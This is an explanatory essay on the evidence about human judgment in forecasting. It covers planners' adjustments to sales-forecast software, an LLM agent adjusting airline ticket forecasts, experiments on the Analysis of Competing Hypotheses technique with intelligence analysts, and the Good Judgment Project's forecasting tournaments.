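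*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, covers 66,068 forecasts. Planners had adjusted only 19% of them, so the evidence about adjustments comes from about 12,900 cases. The three manufacturers, which made medicines, food and household products, adjusted between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The fourth company, a retailer, adjusted 14% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 8% in another.

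The table gives the error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the planners' changes. The means exclude the most extreme values.

| Adjustments | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
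| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast reduced both the mean and the median error in both groups. The manufacturers' upward adjustments are harder to judge. They reduced the median error but raised the mean, because a minority of very bad adjustments outweighed modest gains elsewhere.

This may look worse than it was because errors were measured as a percentage of actual sales. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of 400 is off by 300%, while a forecast of zero is off by only 100%. Forecasts that are much too high therefore count more heavily than those that are much too low. The measure cannot explain everything, since the manufacturers' planners also moved forecasts in the wrong direction in 34% of upward adjustments and 28% of downward ones. At the retailer, the figures were 51%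 and 21%.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that adjustments lowered the mean error by 3.6 percentage points for the manufacturers as a group. Fildes and Goodwin add that the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments, but that figure covers only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed in either direction, the figures in the table imply that a ban would have produced a gain of about 9 points. A ban would also have eliminated the small improvement in the median error from upward adjustments, and Fildes and Goodwin think it unrealistic for most companies.

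The planners succeeded partly because the software was weak. At the retailer, repeating the latest sales figure was more accurate than either the software or the adjusted forecasts. When planners lowered the forecast, they cut the median error from 25.0% to 20.9%, but repeating the latest figure would have cut it to 14.7%. The planners improved on the company's model, but a better model would have left them less to correct, which matters when applying these results to newer systems. Companies still combine software forecasts with human judgment. The trade journal Foresight describes how HP uses machine-learning forecasts with human input for 18,000 products.

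The retailer's planners were not always trying to predict sales when they made the upward adjustments that look very inaccurate. Fildes and Goodwin learned that the planners often wanted a number that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops would not run out of stock. If the software forecast sales of 500, they might enter 550 as the forecast. The regression results in the working paper are what one would expect if the planners regularly added a margin. For the retailer's upward adjustments, the software's forecast, recent sales and recent errors together accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the planners' errors.

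Scoring these numbers as sales forecasts is therefore unfair to the planners. But the practice still caused problems, because other managers could mistake the padded figure for expected sales and nobody at the retailer had worked out how large the margin should be. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely sales first, then adding a margin separately.

### A useful adjustment and a harmful one

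Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 units, but a planner knows that a supermarket chain will promote the product next month. The planner raises the forecast to 800, and the company sells 850. The adjustment reduces the error from 250 units to 50, or from 29.4% of sales to 5.9%, so the forecast value added is 23.5 percentage points.

In Fildes and Goodwin's example of a harmful change, the initial forecast is also 600. The planner raises it to 650, but the company sells 580. The error rises from 20 units (3.4%) to 70 (12.1%), so the forecast value added is minus 8.6 percentage points. The gain from the promotion would offset two mistakes of this size but not three.

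The planner in the first case also had much more room for error. With sales of 850, any forecast between 600 and 1,100 would have been closer than the software's, so the planner could have overestimated the promotion's effect considerably and still helped. In the second case the software was already close, and a reviewer needs to be very precise to improve on a close forecast. Only forecasts between 560 and 600 would have been closer, and every increase made the forecast less accurate.

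Larger adjustments do better partly because planners tend to make them when they know of something that will make the software's forecast badly wrong. Fildes and Goodwin add that senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners usually want a good reason before making one. The manufacturers' planners chose the right direction in 74% of their larger upward adjustments and 55% of their smaller ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%.

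About a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the right direction but left the forecast below actual sales, and these reduced the error by 16 percentage points on average. Another third went in the right direction but too far, and added 8 points. The remaining third went in the wrong direction and added 44 points. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that preventing half of the wrong-direction increases would have improved accuracy by 7 points.

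### Why planners change good forecasts

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) used a common framework to analyse about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though results varied between data sets. The reanalysis confirmed that upward adjustments were more likely to do harm and that downward ones typically helped, particularly when they were large.

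Adjustments improved the forecasts for just over half of the products, but whether the companies gained overall depends on the size of the gains and losses and on how much each product matters. Still, it is a poor result for the time spent on forecast reviews. The pharmaceutical company in the four-company study held 17 of them a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

The reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. They seemed to react to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) gives a large error in the previous forecast as one such cue. This is worrying because companies justify adjustments mainly by pointing to information that their staff have and the software lacks.

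Planners sometimes hear about promotions, price changes and customers' plans before these affect sales. Laboratory experiments reviewed in the 2006 working paper suggest that people usually improve a forecast when they have reliable information about a coming event and random variation does not hide its effect. In similar experiments, people also changed forecasts when they had no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random movements. Lim and O'Connor (1995) found that participants kept doing this even while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

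People easily see patterns in sales figures because almost any movement has a plausible explanation. In the review meetings that Fildes and Goodwin observed, staff might explain a rise in sales by saying that customers had stocked up before a price increase. If customers had not done so the year before, staff could cite high interest rates as the reason. Fildes and Goodwin compare this to financial news from December 2003, when the price of US government bonds rose after US forces captured Saddam Hussein, then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg attributed both movements to the capture.

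Optimism is the most likely reason upward adjustments do worse. Planners work with sales and marketing staff who believe in their own promotions, and a forecast can easily become a target. Fildes and colleagues checked whether planners had expected the right increase but too early, in which case few wrong-direction adjustments should have followed one another. But at the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments that followed a wrong-direction one were also in the wrong direction, and for upward adjustments the figure was 43%. Optimism may not be universal, though. The working paper cites a survey of US companies in which 70% of respondents preferred to forecast too low, and one of British companies that found no preference.

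Committees do not reliably remove optimism from forecasts. The OTexts textbook describes how a panel of researchers and economists adjusted the forecasts of Australia's Tourism Forecasting Committee by consensus, and a panel of government and industry experts then adjusted them again in the same way. Two researchers found in 2008 that the published forecasts of domestic tourism were too high, and they were still too high when compared with data up to 2011. The textbook raises the possibility that the committee confused its forecasts with targets.

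People also want the forecast to be their own. According to OTexts, planners who adjust a number they do not understand feel that they have contributed to it and can now trust it. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that planners make some very small changes mainly to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told them that people in meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, then accept the later ones with little scrutiny because they are tired and feel they have done enough. This evidence is anecdotal, but a company could easily test it with its own records.

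Such records would also help separate informed changes from the rest. If planners wrote "supermarket promotion in week 3" or "recent momentum" next to each change, the company could compute the forecast value added for each type of reason. In a survey of 149 forecasters that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69% said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Even without recorded reasons, a company can partly correct its planners' habitual errors with a formula, and Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that such a correction improved the adjusted forecasts.

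### When a language model makes the adjustments

Language models can now read information that previously only a human planner could bring to a forecast. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, tested this at the travel company Trip.com, on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. A forecasting model, TimesFM, made the initial forecast from past sales. An agent built on a language model then looked up holidays, retrieved sales from the same holidays in earlier years and decided whether to adjust the forecast. The system saved the original forecast, and the agent had to give evidence and a confidence level for each change.

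The largest gain came at the Spring Festival in February 2026, when sales on this route fall sharply. TimesFM did not predict the fall and forecast between 842 and 1,449 tickets a day, in rescaled units. The agent found that daily sales during the previous year's holiday were about 350 to 520, and it replaced each day's forecast with the previous year's figure. This cut the average error for the holiday from 263% to 33%. Prophet, a forecasting program that the researchers had supplied with holiday dates, had an error of 156%.

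In a longer test of 126 days, the agent also reduced the error in all four holiday periods. On the other 106 days, the published figures imply an average error of about 204 units a day for both TimesFM and the agent's adjusted forecasts. The agent seems to have changed little when it had no specific reason to, a restraint human planners often lack. Prophet's average error on those ordinary days was about 153 units, so its total error was slightly lower than the agent's. Combining Prophet's forecasts for ordinary days with the agent's for holidays would have beaten both.

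The holidays on this route are also much easier to correct for than a broken leg, because they are in the calendar. The agent corrected for them mainly by reusing last year's sales. A fixed rule might have done the same, but Liao and colleagues did not test one, nor did they compare the agent with a human planner. They did test whether the agent could learn from its past errors in ordinary weeks. Access to notes on earlier forecasts raised its error from 12.4% to 13.2% in one week and lowered it from 8.0% to 5.2% in the next.

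## Tests of structured analytic techniques on intelligence analysts

Unlike a sales planner, who finds out within weeks whether an adjustment helped, an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a foreign leader was bluffing. Intelligence services have therefore tried to improve how analysts reason, largely by teaching them structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. An institution that wants its staff to review model outputs carefully might adopt a similar procedure.

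### Why intelligence services adopted the techniques

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), devised some of the best-known techniques. He had worked on the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector who some American officials believed was a plant. Heuer concluded that these officials had not tried hard enough to find other explanations for the events that looked suspicious. His procedures require analysts to compare several explanations, in order to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out, or give too much weight to, evidence for a preferred hypothesis.

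The techniques were largely optional until the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which official reviews blamed partly on intelligence failures. Part of the case for the invasion came from an informant code-named Curveball, who falsely claimed to have worked on Iraqi biological weapons. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation by Stephen Coulthart, notes that the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required US analysts to use such techniques. Britain and other countries made similar reforms.

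More than a decade later, the agencies still had little idea whether the techniques worked. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the agencies had made little effort to evaluate them. The reviewers tried one way of evaluating them, by interviewing analysts and reading 63 intelligence reports. This method can show whether analysts use a technique and argue their conclusions well, but not whether the conclusions are right.

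When members of an online forum suggested in 2010 that someone test Heuer's main technique, he replied that common sense was reason enough to trust it. He added that he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not exactly reproduce how intelligence agencies used it.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

The US and British governments both include a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in their handbooks for analysts. Heuer introduced it in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, where he described an eight-step procedure and called it "proven".

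Suppose a country moves tanks to its border, and an analyst across the border has to say why. The analyst first lists the hypotheses: a military exercise, a bluff to win concessions, or preparation for an attack. The analyst then lists the evidence and draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell, the analyst rates how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

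ACH does not define "consistent". In this made-up example, the analyst estimates how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. A likelihood of 90% or more gets +2, 50% to 89% gets +1, 10% to 49% gets −1, and less than 10% gets −2.

| | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks moved at night | 60% (+1) | 60% (+1) | 60% (+1) |
| Army is building field hospitals | 30% (−1) | 20% (−1) | 80% (+1) |
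| Army has cancelled leave | 40% (−1) | 60% (+1) | 90% (+2) |
| Army announced an exercise in advance | 90% (+2) | 50% (+1) | 50% (+1) |
| **ACH score** | **−2** | **−1** | **0** |
| Probability before this evidence | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| **Probability by Bayes' rule** | **79%** | **5%** | **16%** |

In the fourth step, the analyst deletes evidence that does not help distinguish the hypotheses, such as the tanks moving at night. In the fifth, the analyst adds up the negative ratings in each column and ignores the positive ones. The hypothesis with the fewest points against it ranks as the most likely, so ACH puts an attack first and an exercise last.

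In the sixth step, the analyst checks how much the ranking depends on a few items of evidence. If the report of field hospitals turned out to be false, the attack and bluff hypotheses would tie at zero. The analyst then reports the conclusion and lists future events that would support or undermine it, such as the arrival of ammunition.

Bayes' rule gives a different ranking. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of each piece of evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under any one hypothesis. The evidence in the matrix is 3.3 times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. But most such movements in the past were exercises, so an exercise started out 17 times as likely as an attack. After the evidence, an exercise is still about five times as likely. ACH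 gets the ranking wrong because its score leaves out the starting probabilities.

ACH can also go wrong when the hypotheses start out equally likely. Bayes' rule would then give an attack 68%, an exercise 20% and a bluff 11%. ACH would correctly rank an attack first but would still rank a bluff above an exercise. The advance announcement is nearly twice as likely for an exercise as for a bluff, but it doesn't affect the ACH score because it is consistent with both. According to the US handbook, evidence that fits several hypotheses can be judged unimportant, so an analyst who took this literally might delete the announcement from the matrix.

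The evidence for an attack is still useful. It has raised the probability from 5% to 16%, which a government would want to know. But ACH only ranks the hypotheses, so the analyst has to estimate the probability some other way.

### What happened when analysts used it

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half were randomly assigned to take their scheduled ACH training before the experiment and use the technique in it. The other half took the training afterwards and could work however they liked.

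The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and clothing, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work to see how they had reached their answers. The table combines results from both papers.

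| | ACH group | Untrained group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Final conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

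ACH did not improve accuracy. The ACH group's average error was larger, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence against a large benefit than for harm. With 25 people in each group, an effect had to be large, about 0.8 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance.

The groups differed much more clearly in their use of population shares. ACH gives no guidance on starting probabilities, and the analysts trained in it mostly ignored the shares. But they were better at judging which facts were useful. Their ratings of the 12 facts correlated at 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the untrained group. Analysts with better ratings were more accurate in the untrained group, but not noticeably so in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH's scoring rule kept the trained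 analysts from using what they had noticed.

Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed that rule by counting inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day of training, which is what matters to an agency that pays for the training. It cannot show how well analysts would do if they applied every step correctly, but the tank example suggests that following the scoring rule more strictly would not necessarily help.

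Both groups did badly. An analyst who wrote 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of 13.5 points, well below that of either group, and one who copied the population shares would have had an error of 9.5 points. Ranking the tribes by population would have put the wrong tribe first but still correlated at 0.8 with the correct ranking. The correlation was only 0.29 for analysts who used ACH and 0.24 for those who didn't.

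### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tested whether a formula could improve the analysts' probabilities. If a man belongs to exactly one of four tribes, the probabilities that he belongs to each must add up to 100%. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting five points from each removes the excess while changing the numbers as little as possible. They call this coherentization. It reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total would have reduced it to 13. Coherentization improved accuracy about twice as much in the ACH group, whose totals were further from 100%, and left almost no difference in accuracy between the groups.

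Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% less than at the start. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three analysts. The error fell about as much when Mandel and colleagues averaged random numbers in the same way, because averages of random answers approach 25% for each tribe, which is fairly close to the truth in this task. The drop in error is therefore not by itself evidence of the wisdom of crowds. Averaging did bring out some real knowledge, since the averages of larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately, which did not happen with random numbers.

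The corrections cost almost nothing and need no training, so an agency could adopt them easily. But the tribe task has a single set of right answers, and a correction that pulls estimates down towards 25% will look less useful where one hypothesis is nearly certain. The corrected average of 50 analysts was also barely more accurate than the population shares, which every analyst had been given.

### Do messier tasks suit the technique better?

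Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence does not arrive as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore used vaguer evidence in an online experiment with 227 Canadian graduates. Participants read six cases about graffiti and judged whether each suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from a background check that called one of the two possibilities "likely" or "highly likely", and from two informants with official reliability ratings such as "fairly reliable". The cases had no right answers, so the experiment measured whether participants' judgments were consistent with each other and with their own reading of the evidence.

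In one case, the suspect is likely to be a street artist according to a background check and an informant of unknown reliability, but a completely reliable informant says he is a gang member. In the researchers' example of a completed matrix, the gang hypothesis scores −2.5 and the artist hypothesis −4, so ACH favours the gang hypothesis. In a separate example, a participant assumes the three sources are right 75%, 55% and 95% of the time, respectively. Bayes' rule then gives an 84% chance that he is a gang member. Both methods favour the gang hypothesis, but the ACH scores do not show whether the chance is 84% or only 55%.

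ACH did not help on any measure. Three of the cases were mirror images of the other three, so a consistent person would give matching probabilities in each pair. Within each pair, the ACH group's answers differed by 22 points on average and the control group's by 18, and the gap between the groups was just short of statistical significance. In the ACH group, evidence that participants considered no better than a coin toss still moved the scores towards the hypothesis named in it, about a third as much as evidence they considered certain.

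Both groups were also too cautious, and ACH did not reduce this underconfidence. Applying Bayes' rule to the participants' own readings of the evidence gave probabilities averaging 33 percentage points from 50%. Their actual answers, rescaled to add up to 100%, averaged only 13 points from 50%. Mandel and Barnes found similar underconfidence in real intelligence forecasts.

Evidence from different sources often overlaps, and ACH includes no guidance on how to handle this. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, had people act as analysts and judge probabilities before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less consistent with one another afterwards, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from a control group's. Averages of their judgments were more accurate before they used ACH than after, and the gap grew as more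 people's judgments were averaged. They also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

### Does it at least reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer designed ACH to reduce confirmation bias, so a fair assessment should measure that as well as accuracy. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) first reported an early experiment at the research organisation MITRE, which had only 24 participants. ACH reduced the bias in people without experience as analysts but not in those with experience, partly because the experienced ones showed less bias to begin with. In an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues (2020), 191 law students investigated a suspect who seemed guilty. Both the ACH group and a group that had only read about cognitive bias asked more questions that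 could clear the suspect than could incriminate him. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

In an experiment with an intelligence scenario, published in 2019, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence influences the conclusion. In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a book chapter that pools earlier studies, Whitesmith found no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other work. If they don't, experiments on students and the public are more relevant to analysts than defenders of ACH might suppose.

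Analysts may also have less of this bias than Heuer assumed, which would limit how much a technique could reduce it. In the tribe experiment, only four of the 20 untrained analysts whose method was clear relied on supporting evidence alone. When 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets worked through cases that revealed which evidence they were using, 66% balanced supporting and contrary evidence, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% relied on contrary evidence.

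Coulthart reviewed 12 core techniques in 2017 and concluded that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues reject this conclusion because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a suitable control group and almost never measured accuracy. The newer experiments support their view, but Mandel took part in several of them, so more independent tests would be useful.

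### Better results for reasoning

The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it offered a significant advantage.

The most impressive result for any structured technique comes from an online platform on which groups of analysts draft a report together. *Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* describes a large study of the platform, which uses a new technique called Contending Analyses. Groups of professional analysts wrote reports on the platform that scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for quality of reasoning than reports written with their usual work methods. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen report from the platform would score higher than a randomly chosen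 report written the usual way about 83% of the time.

This result does not show how much the technique contributed, because the platform also let analysts share ideas and improve each other's drafts. Nor does it show whether the conclusions were more often correct, since it concerns the quality of the reasoning. Reasoning is also hard to score. US intelligence has official criteria for it, but according to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, nobody had tested them empirically before.

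Another experiment tested structure separately from teamwork. Researchers at Syracuse University and several partner universities had people with at least a bachelor's degree work on intelligence-style problems in a web application. Some worked without help, some used a technique with a fixed order of steps, and others used TRACE, a tool that supported their reasoning without prescribing an order. The TRACE group reasoned best. Unlike ACH, the fixed technique had no matrix and counted supporting evidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about ACH. But it suggests that some help with reasoning is useful and that requiring a fixed order of steps may not be.

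A fixed procedure can still work if its steps follow the rules of probability. Karvetski and Mandel describe a 2015 experiment in which Mandel taught analysts to draw a tree that divides imagined cases into groups, like the 100 ceasefires in the new commander example. Before the lesson, 53% of the analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. Afterwards, 83% did. Mandel had no untrained group for comparison, so practice may explain some of the gain. He also tested the analysts immediately after the lesson, so the gain may not have lasted.

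### Correcting too far and adding noise

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argue that many techniques have two basic flaws. One is that they treat bias as if it could go in only one direction. Intelligence training warns against overconfidence, for example, but rarely against underconfidence. If analysts say 70% for events that happen 80% of the time, a warning that makes them say 65% moves them further from the truth. The warning would help only if they were overconfident to begin with, and an agency cannot know this without scoring their forecasts.

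ACH could cause a similar problem with confirmation bias. Someone who looks only for evidence against each hypothesis can reject a true one because of a single bad report, however much evidence supports it. The experiments provide little direct evidence that this happens, and most analysts in the tribe experiment counted evidence on both sides, which partly protected them from this error.

The other flaw is that the techniques can add noise. Noise in intelligence judgments is an old problem. In 1951 an official US estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who helped write it, asked his colleagues what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A technique with many vague steps gives analysts more chances to differ. One analyst may take "consistent" to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, while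 another may take it to mean that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence.

Mandel and colleagues show how much a small difference can matter. Three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A, and three count somewhat more strongly against hypothesis B. All give A a total of −5. For B, the first analyst rates all three pieces −2, for a total of −6. The second rates two of them −2 and one −1, for −5, and the third rates all of them −1, for −3. So the first ranks A as more likely, the second has a tie and the third ranks B as more likely, although they agree about the evidence. (The paper gives the first and third rankings the wrong way round.)

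The experiments provide some evidence that structured techniques can make analysts less consistent. Only one of the 25 analysts in the ACH group applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring could be checked. Consistency was also slightly lower in the graffiti cases. Neither result is strong, but agencies often assume that a technique can do no harm, and these findings give them reason to check.

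### What defenders value besides accuracy

Some defenders accept that the gains in accuracy may be small. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that structured techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend. A written analysis lets colleagues see which assumptions mattered and helps the organisation learn from its mistakes. Heuer likewise recommended ACH for controversial questions because it leaves an audit trail. He also thought accuracy was a poor test, because an analyst can reason well from the available evidence and still be wrong.

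Heuer's point applies to single judgments, but over many judgments better reasoning should produce better scores. The tribe task also avoids the problem of luck, because it compares analysts' probabilities with those that the evidence supports. An audit trail provides useful transparency only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. For nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group, the final conclusion did not match their matrix, so the matrix would have misled a supervisor who checked it.

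Gustafson also argues that the discipline these techniques impose reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgment. This is possible, but such failures are too rare to show up in experiments with a few dozen people. Learning from past mistakes requires a record of probabilities and outcomes, which an agency can keep with or without a matrix. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue for combining structured techniques with forecasting methods, which would make the techniques' effects easier to measure.

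### Using such a procedure to review a model

The analysts in these experiments weighed evidence and did not review a model's output, so the results cannot show whether a structured technique would make people better at spotting a model's mistakes, or more or less willing to accept its output. But some of the problems with ACH come from its arithmetic, and would remain if analysts used it to review a model's output.

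Suppose the 85% probability of an exercise in the tank example came from a model with a good record. ACH has no suitable place for this estimate. A reviewer who left it out would rank an attack first and override the model, although the new evidence justifies lowering the probability of an exercise only to 79%. If the reviewer instead entered the estimate as another row of evidence, even rating it highly inconsistent with both a bluff and an attack would only tie an exercise with an attack at −2, with a bluff at −3.

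As with the broken leg, the reviewer may also double-count information that the model has already used. Some people treated perfectly correlated clues as independent, so many reviewers would probably not allow for the overlap even if they knew about it.

The statistical corrections apply more directly to model outputs. If a language model gives separate probabilities for an exercise, a bluff and an attack that add up to 130%, software can rescale them to total 100% before anyone reviews them. The institution should test on past cases whether this improves accuracy, as it would for human forecasts.

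No published experiment seems to have had intelligence analysts use ACH or a similar checklist to review a model's output. A useful experiment would give two groups of analysts the same outputs and have only one group use the procedure. It would also score the model alone, because a tedious procedure could raise accuracy merely by discouraging analysts from overriding the model.

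## Forecasting tournaments between people

Most experiments on structured techniques used invented cases, so they could not show who is good at judging real events. Forecasting tournaments test this directly. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes them as competitions on equal terms that show who gives the most accurate probabilities and on which topics.

### How a tournament scores judgment

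A tournament question needs a deadline and an outcome that nobody can dispute. In September 2011, for example, organisers asked whether the European Union would make Serbia a candidate for membership by December 31. Forecasters could give a probability and change it on any day until the question closed. Serbia did not become a candidate by the deadline.

The organisers score each forecaster's latest probability each day and average the results, so updating early improves the score. Someone who gave Serbia a 40% chance for the first half of the period and 10% for the second half would have a Brier score of 0.085. Someone who said 30% throughout would have a slightly worse score of 0.09, despite starting closer to the truth.

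Forecasters can also get good scores by picking easy questions. Researchers therefore compare each person's score with other people's scores on the same question before averaging across questions.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five university-based groups forecast events in world politics and economics. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won by a wide margin every year. Its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

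The project also ran experiments on its own volunteers, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module of about 45 minutes, which covered looking up how often similar events had happened before, averaging estimates from several sources, and avoiding errors such as overconfidence. They also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, whose members could share news and criticise each other's reasoning.

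The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. These figures are half the published ones, which use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. The superforecasters in the last row were the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, whom the project grouped into elite teams.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
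| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the error of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork reduced the error of untrained people by 18%. Training also reduced the error of people in teams by about 13% in those weeks, but did not help them in the first or last week. Still, 45 minutes of training had a measurable effect over a season of eight to ten months, which is more than the studies of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses found for that technique. The effects of training and teamwork both remained when Mellers and colleagues allowed for how early and how often people forecast.

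In the first year, forecasters in another group worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They did better than people who saw nothing and worse than people in teams, so discussion seems to have helped more than seeing others' forecasts alone. But these scores are for individuals. Team members probably make more similar mistakes, so averaging their forecasts should improve accuracy less than averaging independent ones.

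Better forecasting methods can still do worse on a particular question. One tournament question asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical frequency, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, while untrained people working alone scored 0.66, where lower is better.

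### Does the skill last?

The top forecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, which they should have done if those forecasters had merely been lucky in the first. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes the same result two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next among all forecasters, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. At that correlation, someone two standard deviations better than average in one year should be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. The superforecasters should therefore have slipped somewhat, but working in elite teams may have prevented this. They were not assigned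 to those teams at random, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their talent from the benefits of working with other skilled forecasters.

Superforecasters also worked much harder. In the second year, they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. But they were already well ahead in a question's first week, before most of their later forecasts could have helped.

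Rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made the forecasts significantly less accurate, so even their fine distinctions contained information. Sales planners' small adjustments, by contrast, often made forecasts worse.

### Weighting and sharpening the average

The project's best formula for combining forecasts gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with a record of accuracy or effort. It then usually pushed the average away from 50%, a step forecasters call extremizing.

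Suppose three analysts each start at 50% and then raise their estimate to 70%. If all three read the same report, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. If each found an independent piece of evidence, the combined estimate should be 93%. This is because 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and multiplying the odds for the three pieces gives 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 = 12.7, which is a probability of 93%. Real analysts share some of their evidence, so the right answer is between 70% and 93%. The formula raises the average odds to a power that the researchers estimate from past questions. A power of 1 would leave the estimate at 70%, a power of 2 would raise it to 84%, and a power of 3 would raise it to 93%.

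Mellers and colleagues report that this combination was up to 60% more accurate than the simple average of a control group's forecasts. The control group were different people, so the improvement probably reflects better forecasters as well as a better formula for combining forecasts.

### Information or scatter?

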